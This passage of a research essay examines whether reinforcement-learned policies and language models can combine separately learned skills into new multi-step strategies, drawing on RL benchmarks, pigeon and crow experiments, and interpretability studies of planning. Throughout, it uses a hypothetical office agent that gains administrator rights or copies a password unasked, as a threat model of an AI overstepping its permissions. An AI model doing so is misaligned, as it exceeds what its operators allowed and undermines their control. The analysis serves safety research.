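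That freedom to explore also makes it harder to know what never happened in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues controlled where the boxes started and where they had to go, but the agent chose what to do in between. It seems to have been free to lift the box that was already in place. Over 500 million steps, some episodes may well have moved all three boxes by chance, and the algorithms could have learned from them. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Monte Carlo methods can handle new combinations of starts and goals, but weaker evidence that they can assemble a sequence that never occurred in training.

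### Tests on fixed logs

A fixed log removes most of this doubt, because researchers know what every training episode contains. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of such logs with tests of stitching. It illustrates stitching with an agent that moves two objects in a single episode, although every episode in its data moved only one. In the maze logs for stitching, each training episode covers at most four blocks. In the largest maze, the distance from start to goal can reach 30 blocks, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

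In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on new versions of these logs. Their own method, like that of Ghugare and colleagues, gives an imitation policy extra goals to learn from. The goals come from a second network, which predicts where the agent might end up if it mixed the behaviours in the log. They trained two versions of this network. The Monte Carlo version learned only from states that actually came later in the same episode. The temporal-difference version also learned from its own predictions about later states, so it could predict places that no episode had reached from a given starting point. The policy used the predictions only in training and afterwards chose its actions from its current state and goal.

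| Method | Average success in four mazes |
|---|---|
| Contrastive reinforcement learning (Monte Carlo) | 4% |
| Q-learning variant that first picks a subgoal | 30% |
| Imitation | 31% |
| Q-learning variant without subgoals | 35% |
| Imitation with predicted goals, Monte Carlo | 37% |
| Imitation with goals from similar states in other episodes | 50% |
| Learning distances between states | 58% |
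| Imitation with predicted goals, temporal difference | 79% |

The difference was clearest in the largest maze. Imitation never succeeded there, either alone or with the Monte Carlo goals, but it succeeded 54% of the time with the temporal-difference goals. A test with a simulated robot arm is closer to how composition might occur in an office. Each training episode contained a single job, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, and the test required several jobs in a row. Imitation alone succeeded 13% of the time, and the temporal-difference goals raised this to 52%. Imitation alone reached 44% when it learned from longer episodes of varied play.

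These results qualify the claim that Monte Carlo methods stitch. Contrastive reinforcement learning did well with the boxes but almost always failed in the mazes. Its results varied widely even within these tests, however. When the agent was a simulated four-legged robot that saw only images, it averaged 56%, the same as the method Lawson and colleagues devised. Temporal-difference learning did not always succeed either, since one Q-learning variant did hardly better than imitation. Rankings also change with the task. The variant that picks subgoals reached only 30% in these mazes, but *MSPR* (2026) reports that it averaged 87% on a different selection of stitching tests, compared with 32% for imitation and 30% for contrastive learning.

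Temporal-difference learning therefore seems to help most when a path needs many joins, while a network can sometimes make a few joins without it by generalizing between states it represents as similar. Developers often train language-model agents on the outcome of whole attempts, which is closer to Monte Carlo learning than to Q-learning. The results give some reason to expect such agents to stitch less reliably, but no reason to assume that they can't.

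### Did training reinforce the new path?

No episode in the office log contained the whole strategy, so by the definition used here, training never reinforced it. But because the account earned a reward, Q-learning made the agent more likely to visit the store. Someone could reasonably say the algorithm reinforced the path one piece at a time.

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a procedure that draws random transitions from a model of the environment and applies the Q-learning update to each. The book classes this as planning, and under suitable conditions the procedure finds the best policy for the model. An algorithm that replays a log does almost the same thing, except that it draws transitions from the log instead of a model. Sutton's earlier paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), describes Dyna, a system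 that combines learning and planning by alternating between the real world and a learned model of it.

The averaging learner can be understood in the same way. Someone could draw a map of the office from the log, mark that half of all visits to the store end with a new account, and work backward to the desk. They would also get 0.45. *Batch TD(0) as Dynamic Programming on the Empirical MRP* explains that this match holds generally for temporal-difference learning that replays a fixed log until its estimates settle. In a related result, Lawson and colleagues prove that if their method's predictions were exact and it used no other goals, it would weight each recorded action by its estimated value for reaching the goal. This amounts to one round of improvement on the mixed policy.

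In these cases the learning rule does during training what a planner does at run time, which is to compare where each action leads and favour the better one. The finished policy then only looks up the result. A sceptic could object that the policy didn't find a new strategy, because the search took place in training and reward selected the outcome. That is a fair description of Q-learning, so a developer who uses such a method should treat every path that can be pieced together from the log as one that training may have selected. If a path passes through 20 shared situations and the log contains three ways to continue from each, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths, too many to test one by one.

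The objection doesn't apply to the copying policy, which opens the account a quarter of the time although nothing in its training compared consequences. But copying doesn't steer the policy toward the end of the path, so the full path becomes rare as the number of junctions grows. The Monte Carlo learners that moved an extra box are a harder case. Their updates used only what had followed in each episode, so any joining must have come from the network treating similar situations alike. That would hardly count as planning in advance. If their training really never included the full sequence, they are a better example than the copying policy of habits that combined by themselves.

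None of the four learners in the office could have opened an administrator account if no episode in the log had opened one. Copying would give that action a probability of zero, and the other rules would have no reward from it to pass back to the desk. Stitching can therefore explain how a learner combines recorded steps, but not how an invented strategy comes to include a step that no episode contained.

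## Have separately learned skills been seen to combine?

Psychologists have run an experiment on pigeons that resembles the invented office log example, with unusually tight control over what each bird had learned. They were responding to Wolfgang Köhler, who reported in 1917 that a chimpanzee had failed to reach a banana, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a crate toward it, jumped up and tore the banana down. Köhler attributed the solution to insight rather than trial and error, but nobody knew what the chimpanzee had already learned about crates.

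### Pigeons taught in pieces

Pigeons don't normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things, so an experimenter can decide which of these skills a bird has. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, taught the two skills separately. They rewarded a bird for pushing a small cardboard box toward a green spot placed at random along the chamber wall. At other times they fixed the box to the floor under a hanging toy banana and rewarded the bird for climbing up and pecking the banana. They also left the bird alone with the banana until the bird stopped flying or jumping at it.

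In the test, they hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. They had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box when the banana was present, and had trained the birds not to push it when the spot was absent. So a bird that pushed the box to the banana, climbed up and pecked would be combining individually reinforced behaviors into a sequence that training had never reinforced.

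The first three birds with this training behaved almost identically. Each stretched toward the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push the box toward the banana, correcting the direction as it went. Each stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked, all within two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but the researchers had added very bright lights for filming, and it finished within four minutes after they dimmed the lights. Seven other birds had different training.

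| What the bird had learned | Birds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to a target, climbing and pecking, not jumping or flying | 4 | All solved the problem |
| The same, but nobody had trained it out of jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing with no target | 2 | Both pushed aimlessly, and one solved the problem after more than 14 minutes |
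| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing | 2 | Neither reached the banana, even with the box already under it |

Epstein and colleagues explained the end of the sequence by what they called automatic chaining. When the bird pushes the box under the banana, it recreates the situation in which it learned to climb and peck, which sets off the climbing. The three steps to administrator rights depended on the same kind of link between one practised task and the next. The researchers were less sure why the birds pushed the box toward the banana, but suggested that its association with food had made it a target, like the spot.

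Pigeons also formed longer chains of separately trained behaviours. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, Epstein (1985) trained climbing, pushing and pecking separately. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) added opening a door, then put the box behind the door and the banana out of reach. The pigeon quickly combined all four behaviours. Each experiment used only one pigeon, so they show that such chains can form but provide little evidence of how often they do.

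### Did the pigeons understand the problem?

Chaining needs no planning, but a bird that pictured the box under the banana before pushing it would have behaved in much the same way. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They first repeated the original test with two birds and a wooden box. One bird solved it in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box all over the arena for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, but never climbed up.

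In training, that second bird had received food the moment its box touched the target, and nobody had trained it not to push when the target was absent. It may have just learned to push until food arrived. Cook and Fowler added periods when pushing earned nothing, and a two-second wait between reaching the target and getting the food. The bird then solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. So whether the two habits combined seems to have depended on a small change in how training delivered its rewards.

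In the main test, the researchers taught pigeons to push two blue boxes equally well, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and blunt metal prongs on top that kept a bird from standing on it. A pigeon that understood why it needed a box should have moved only the flat one. One bird that had already solved the single-box problem pushed both boxes in two tests of about ten minutes and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three of its tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it also moved both boxes and often pushed them away from the banana. With only the flat box in the arena, it took 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, because it later learned within one session to push only the one with prongs.

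Cook and Fowler concluded that learned habits explained the behaviour better than an understanding of means and ends. This is plausible, but they tested very few birds, and the test required knowing that prongs would stop a bird from standing, as well as planning. The birds had practised standing only on boxes of other colours, so a pigeon might have planned well without knowing this.

The bird that kept succeeding seems not to have known which box would help, yet it reached the banana every time because only the flat box could make climbing work. When mistakes only waste time, a chain of habits can lead to the goal without any understanding of why it works.

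### Crows are a harder case

New Caledonian crows solve more difficult problems, but it is less clear that they do so by habit. Some pull up meat hanging from a perch on a string, apparently without practice. Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, made it harder for the birds to see the meat as they pulled. Experienced crows became less efficient and made more errors. Inexperienced crows either failed or solved the problem by trial and error, but two did as well as the experienced birds when a mirror let them watch the meat.

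This fits an account in which seeing the meat come closer rewards each pull. If that account is right, string pulling is a poor model for a finished policy, because the crow is still learning as it pulls. A trained network with fixed weights can choose its next action from what it sees, but reward can't strengthen that action during the task.

Crows also make mistakes that a good planner would avoid. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, 2016) gave them a device that released food when something heavy fell down a tube. The crows worked out that they could drop stones into it, but ignored the stones' weight.

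Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave crows a task in which they needed one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the rest. A review, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, treats this as conclusive evidence that the birds can plan up to three steps ahead. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, found that crows could choose a tool for an apparatus ten minutes before they could reach it.

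An impressive performance by a crow is therefore weak evidence about reactive policies, since the crow may have planned it. The word "insight" adds to the confusion because, as *The irreconcilability of insight* documents, some researchers use it for the spontaneous joining of learned behaviours and others for imagining a solution before acting. The pigeons are better evidence because we know what they had learned and their errors look like habit.

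### New games and unexpected tactics

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, simulated hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers earned it for finding them. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the arena, which the developers hadn't known was possible.

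Training reinforced riding boxes because it won games, even though nobody wrote a reward specifically for it. The fully trained seekers were therefore repeating rewarded behaviour. Only the earliest rides were new, and they presumably happened by chance while seekers were using ramps and boxes in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that practised actions can combine by chance and that reward can then make the combination routine. It doesn't show whether a combination can become routine without ever earning a reward.

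In DeepMind's 2021 XLand project, agents trained on hundreds of thousands of automatically generated games in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each game set a goal, such as standing near a certain object or keeping an opponent in view. After training, the agents did well at many games that the developers had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents had memory but ran no search before acting, so these results bear more directly on reactive policies.

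However, DeepMind withheld only games, and a new game can require behaviour the agents had already learned. Hiding behind a wall had probably earned reward in thousands of earlier games with different rules. As with the agents that moved an extra box, nobody can check billions of training steps to find out which sequences never occurred. XLand gives strong evidence of transfer, and some composition probably took place as well, but the experiment can't separate the two.

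Developers can also train agents to combine skills. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) describes agents that keep a set of learned skills and a separate function for combining them. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent may need to collect food and avoid ghosts at the same time. The agent can reuse its skills in many combinations, but unlike the pigeons, it has practised combining them.

### When language models practise only the parts

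Researchers can design similar experiments for language models. They take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further with rewards for correct answers, and choose which skills and combinations earn those rewards. Most of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they are not reactive in the sense used here. The experiments can still help answer the more general question of whether practice on separate skills is enough to produce a combination.

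He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on questions about data structures, which are ways for a program to organize information. The simplest is an ordered list. A single-operation question gives the model a list and asks it to insert or delete one item. A chained question gives it a series of insertions and deletions and asks for the final list. They trained one copy of a model only on single operations and another only on chains, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Both copies trained on structures with 5 to 10 items and were tested on structures with up to 30.

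Practice on chains helped with both chains and single operations. Practice on single operations helped much less with chains, giving a small improvement when the chain contained only insertions and little or none when it mixed insertions with deletions. So models that could do both operations still had trouble switching between them.

Tasks that branch were the hardest. To build a segment tree, a model must repeatedly split a list of numbers in half, summarize the smallest pieces and merge the summaries. All the models performed each of these operations almost perfectly on its own. But when a model had practised only the separate operations, its accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. A model that had practised building whole trees did far better, though its accuracy also fell steeply.

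He and colleagues also ran a small experiment closer to office work, in which models called software functions to meet a user's request. Training on requests that needed one call did not generalize well to requests that needed several. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After reward-based training, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

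### Why good parts can make a bad whole

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single operations, and let T be the number of operations in a chain. They prove that the chance of getting the chain wrong is at most

C × ε,

where C measures how well the practice questions cover the situations that come up in the chain. To find C, take each situation, divide the number of times it is expected to occur in a correct chain by its share of the practice questions, and keep the largest result. If practice contains every situation in exactly the right proportions, C equals T. A model with a 1% error rate then fails on at most 20% of chains with 20 operations. But suppose that every chain passes through a situation that makes up only one in 1,000 practice questions. C is then at least 1,000, and the formula guarantees nothing.

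A high C means that the chain can fail in the worst case, but not that it will. Suppose a model must insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list, in order, and it always gets the first 19 insertions right and the last one wrong. If practice covers all 20 equally, the model's error rate is only 5%, yet it never completes the chain. If its errors had been independent, with a 5% chance at every step, it would have completed about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). High scores on separate steps are therefore a poor predictor of how well a model does them in a row.

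Branching tasks add another problem, because the model must sometimes choose which of several possible operations to do next. Practice on one operation at a time never presents that choice, so we don't know how the model will choose, even if it scores perfectly on every operation.

These experiments may understate what an agent could do on a real computer. The model has to keep track of the list itself and gets no feedback until it has answered. A computer stores its files and permissions, just as the box stayed where the pigeon had pushed it, and an agent can check them after every command. Training was also brief, at about 19,000 attempts per model, and the models were fairly small, with 4 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models and more data did lead to unseen combinations, provided that training covered enough of the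 possibilities.

In one respect, though, answering the chained questions is easier than acting in an office. The questions list the operations in order, so the model never has to discover the sequence.

### Learning to combine

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they argue that a model that already knows individual functions can learn, through reward, to apply one to the result of another, and that this is a new skill. Their models predicted what a function would do to a string of letters. For example, if g repeats a string and f reverses it, g turns "ab" into "abab", and f(g(ab)) is "baba".

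For the reward stage, Yuan and colleagues published level-one problems, which use a single function, and level-two problems, which put one function inside another. They also published test problems at level eight. A model trained at level two has therefore been rewarded for combining functions, even if it has never seen the particular combinations in the test. By contrast, nobody had rewarded the pigeons for combining pushing with climbing.

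*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that some prior experience of combining skills can matter a lot. It rewarded models for solving chains of three to five short calculations, in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Models that had earlier seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially. Models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve at all, even though they could do each part, probably because they almost never got a full chain right and so were almost never rewarded. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the more optimistic finding, and claims only that some combined examples appear essential in its own setting.

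In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on ordinary mathematics by joining problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next. On four sets of competition-level problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 16.6% when trained on the original, separate problems and 18.8% when trained on an equal number of two-part problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 15.5% and 30.1%. The test problems were not made by joining others, so the gains may come from harder practice as much as from any skill at combining.

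Practice on separate problems also seems to help with two-part problems. In a preliminary experiment, Xu and colleagues compared a smaller model with a version that had received further reward-based training on ordinary problems. The training raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on ordinary problems and by 6.6 points on two-part versions. But an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several steps, so this training also involved some practice at combining steps.

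In these studies, models mostly failed at new combinations when they had practised isolated operations, and often succeeded when their training included other combinations. Combining skills seems to be partly a skill itself, which transfers to new combinations. The failures therefore give developers little reassurance, because an agent that maintains office computers will practise many jobs with several steps, and that practice may help it with sequences that training never rewarded.

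### Which combinations are hardest

Difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. They trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with more. The figures below are generous because a puzzle counts as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct.

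| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (in training) | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 (new) | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 (new) | 41% | 45% | 45% |

Larger puzzles mostly test whether a model can repeat familiar steps more times. To test new combinations of a familiar length, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C or on the four-number patterns that extend it. Before training, the model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. After practice on other patterns, it learned to use the removed ones too, starting with the three-number version.

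This is one of the clearer cases of composition in a language model, though its strength depends on how thoroughly the pattern was excluded from training. Any correct expression earned the reward, and some puzzles have several. For example, with the numbers 4, 2 and 1 and a target of 3, both 4 − 2 + 1 and 4 ÷ 2 + 1 are correct. If puzzles like this remained in the training set, they would reward the missing pattern by accident.

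Accuracy also depended on the shape of the solution. One way to make 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part that makes it a good start. When the smallest model's four-number answers had this shape, with one number before the main division sign and three after it, 61% were right. The figure was 77% with three numbers before the sign and one after, and 88% with two on each side. For the largest model, the figures were 80%, 83% and 91%, in the same order.

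Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck" and describe it as a fundamental difficulty for models that produce their output in order. But they report that it didn't appear when they trained models on worked answers instead of rewards, so it looks more like an effect of the training method than a fixed limit.

If something similar holds for agents, they are least likely to combine skills into strategies whose first step looks pointless until much later, such as copying a password that will be useful only after next week's maintenance. Strategies in which each step makes the next one look natural, like the pigeons' solution, should be much easier.

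### Making unlikely combinations common

The models in these experiments could reason at length. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) comes closer to the reactive case, because its tasks require an output sequence directly and it describes no written reasoning beforehand. In one task, a model translates a command such as "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. Training included every individual action and every rule for joining actions, but none of the combinations in the test.

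The researchers first trained models to copy correct answers, then rewarded them for getting the whole sequence right. The hardest test required longer sequences than any in training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 11.88% of these right before training with rewards. Rewards raised this to 18.49%, or to 23.44% when the model also earned partial credit for choosing the right actions and the right overall structure. Accuracy declined as the sequences got longer. When the test used new combinations without the extra length, models usually started with much higher scores and gained less from rewards. On one such test, accuracy rose from 69.03% to 71.52%.

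Fu and Liu also gave the models ten tries at each command and checked whether any was correct. On the test with longer sequences, the copying model succeeded 23.77% of the time and the model with the simple reward 23.81%. So the reward had made correct sequences more likely on the first try but had hardly extended the range of sequences the model could produce. Before the reward stage, the model's mistakes contained fragments common in its training data more often than afterward, which suggests that familiar patterns had been crowding out the right answers.

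Rewards for other sequences made the test sequences more likely, even though none of the test sequences had ever earned a reward. This is direct evidence for a possibility that the argument from exploration left open. The effect was modest, and the policy still failed to produce about three-quarters of the longer sequences in ten tries.

### Combining skills without a request

All the language-model experiments asked the model to solve a problem, whereas an agent that takes administrator rights while repairing a printer does something nobody asked for. A model may be able to carry out every step when prompted, yet have nothing that would trigger the sequence during an ordinary job. The reverse is also possible, as with the copying agent in the office log. A puzzle score therefore measures an ability but is a poor guide to how often a model will use it unprompted.

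The pigeons are closer to the unrequested case because nobody could tell them what to do, but their training had given them a reason to approach the banana. Epstein and colleagues tested birds that had learned to push the box toward the green spot but not to peck the banana. These birds pushed the box toward the banana only after the researchers taught them to peck the banana.

So the pigeons found a new route to something that training had already made rewarding. If an office agent's habits work similarly, it won't seek administrator rights just because it knows how to find passwords, log in and edit permissions. Its training must also have made those rights, or something they lead to, rewarding.

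## Is a policy that does this still reactive?

A sceptic could accept all these results but deny that the policies are reactive, arguing that any policy that finds a new multi-step strategy must be planning internally, even if its developers never gave it a way to plan. The copying agent in the office log is a simple counterexample, though it opens accounts only by luck. The objection is stronger when a policy reliably reaches distant goals in new situations, and researchers have tested the objection by examining the internals of networks that do this.

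### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A badly placed box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each of these runs is called a tick.

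The researchers counted an agent as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a given square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer held for the square and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

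Across a whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, a path first followed an attractive route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was evaluating its plans, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of individual examples.

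The network might have held these predictions without using them to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They changed the network's activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and would identify the first step of the long route as planned. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random changes of about the same size.

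| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of the random changes varied widely, but the planned moves clearly influenced what the agent did. In examples where the researchers compared the plans before and after a change, the agent had changed its plan for the whole route.

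The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, it gained 15 extra ticks, and the plans that the probes read predicted its later actions better. Waiting hardly helped it solve more puzzles early in training, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes could read its plans well. A table of stored responses would not improve with waiting, because the board stays the same.

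By the definition used here, this agent is a planner, although its design alone might suggest it is reactive. It shows that training on rewards alone can produce planning. But Sokoban is a favourable case for learning to plan because every level is different, like the randomly generated mazes for which Vendrov made an exception. The agent's network was also laid out like the board, with a position for every square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

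### Looking ahead in a single pass

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally uses a tree search, but its policy network can also play without one. The network computes a probability for each legal move from the board in one forward pass through 15 layers, with no repeated ticks. Even so, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most human players.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the network's activity for one square at a time from the altered version into the original. If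 this spoiled the answer, the original activity for that square must have held information the network needed.

The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Copying its activity at the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The network also has a connection that often carries information from this square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting the single number for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

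Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's policy network considers several lines of play rather than only one, and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from one position to another. So a single forward pass can do at least some of what a planner does. However, unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela's policy network was trained to imitate a tree search's choices, so it may hold a compressed version of that search.

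Looking ahead does not always determine which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, and its estimate of the chance of winning favoured the winning move in 97% of them. Most of the winning moves began a line that sacrificed a piece, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the network's activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

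In these positions, a habit of caution overrode a line the network had already found. A single network can therefore do some planning and still act from habit. If an office agent worked like this, trained caution might stop it from carrying out a harmful strategy it had found, but its behaviour would not show that it had found one.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models learn to predict the next word, but they sometimes prepare for a word further ahead. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested this on many models with simpler methods in *What's the plan?* (2026). They altered a model's activity at the end of one line to favour a particular rhyme, such as "-ight". This changed both the rhyme in the next line and the words leading up to it. They found the same effect when models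 answered questions, and in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

These models clearly prepare for what comes later, but this is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. A model could settle on one rhyme and write toward it without comparing it with any other. It was also trained on many poems whose authors wrote toward a rhyme, so it may have learned the habit by imitation. Similarly, an office agent could begin a familiar procedure while already representing its last step, without considering any other procedure.

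### How much can a model work out without writing?

A model that answers immediately has to do any reasoning inside its forward passes. Researchers often test this with questions that require two facts. To answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", a model has to know that Kevin's favorite is Python and who created Python. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts, so they could not have memorized the answers. They could often combine an invented fact with a real one. They failed to combine two invented facts unless the two had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

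*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies a pattern that may help explain this. Models combine facts reliably when the second step stays within what they saw in training, but they fail when it doesn't, even if they have learned both facts separately. Most models have probably had to use the fact about Python's creator in many contexts, but they have seen an invented fact only in the form they learned it. Their failures resemble those of models trained only on single list operations.

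The newest models can do much more. In 2026 researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems without letting it reason in writing. In 31 of the sets, each answer was a single token (a word or piece of a word).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37% | 70% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
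| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The researchers also estimated how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for a model to succeed at it 50% of the time without writing. The estimate was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and between 8 minutes and an hour for Astra. Astra got almost everything right on ten of the sets, which left too few hard problems to find its limit. So the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without this assumption, their estimate for Astra was about two and a half hours, but very uncertain. One critic saw no good reason to expect Astra to fail every longer task.

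Even an accurate figure would not measure how much Astra plans, because some tasks that take people a long time, such as arithmetic, need no planning. The puzzle results are more informative, but they are mixed. Astra did badly at sudoku and KenKen, which people often solve by trying a number and undoing it when it fails. It did much better at chess and the Tower of London, where thinking ahead also helps. It may have learned good rules for some kinds of puzzle without being able to search in general.

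Like the Sokoban agent, Astra sometimes did better with extra computation. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, so the improvement presumably came from the extra processing they allowed. On several other tests the numbers made little difference, and on one test about scheming, shorter lists lowered the score.

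Some people believe that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs through the same layers several times before producing each word, though Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calls these claims rumours. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping to overcome the two-fact failures. If looped models become common, a single forward pass will no longer be a useful test of whether a policy is reactive, because one pass could contain a lot of deliberation. The Sokoban agent's three ticks already raise this problem.

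### What a capable agent must know

A mathematical result seems at first to support the sceptic. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to n smaller goals or a choice between such chains. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success must be at least 90% of the best possible.

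Let P be the true probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows only what the agent does for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an action that works half the time and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 24 percentage points if the agent can handle chains of 11 goals, and at most about 7 points if it can handle chains of 101.

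The proof gives the agent choices between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often a login succeeds. We could ask the agent to try 100 times and achieve either at most 60 successes or more than 60, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent chooses the likelier result. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 60. If the agent switches its choice at around 70, we can infer, without looking inside it, that the login probably works about 70% of the time.

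Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer chains.

But the theorem does not show that the agent plans, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A book that listed the best first turn for every journey would contain a lot of information about the road network, and a patient reader could work out which roads were slow. A driver using it would still only be looking up the next turn. Temporal-difference learning can produce a policy like this because it builds knowledge about the consequences of actions into the values it stores.

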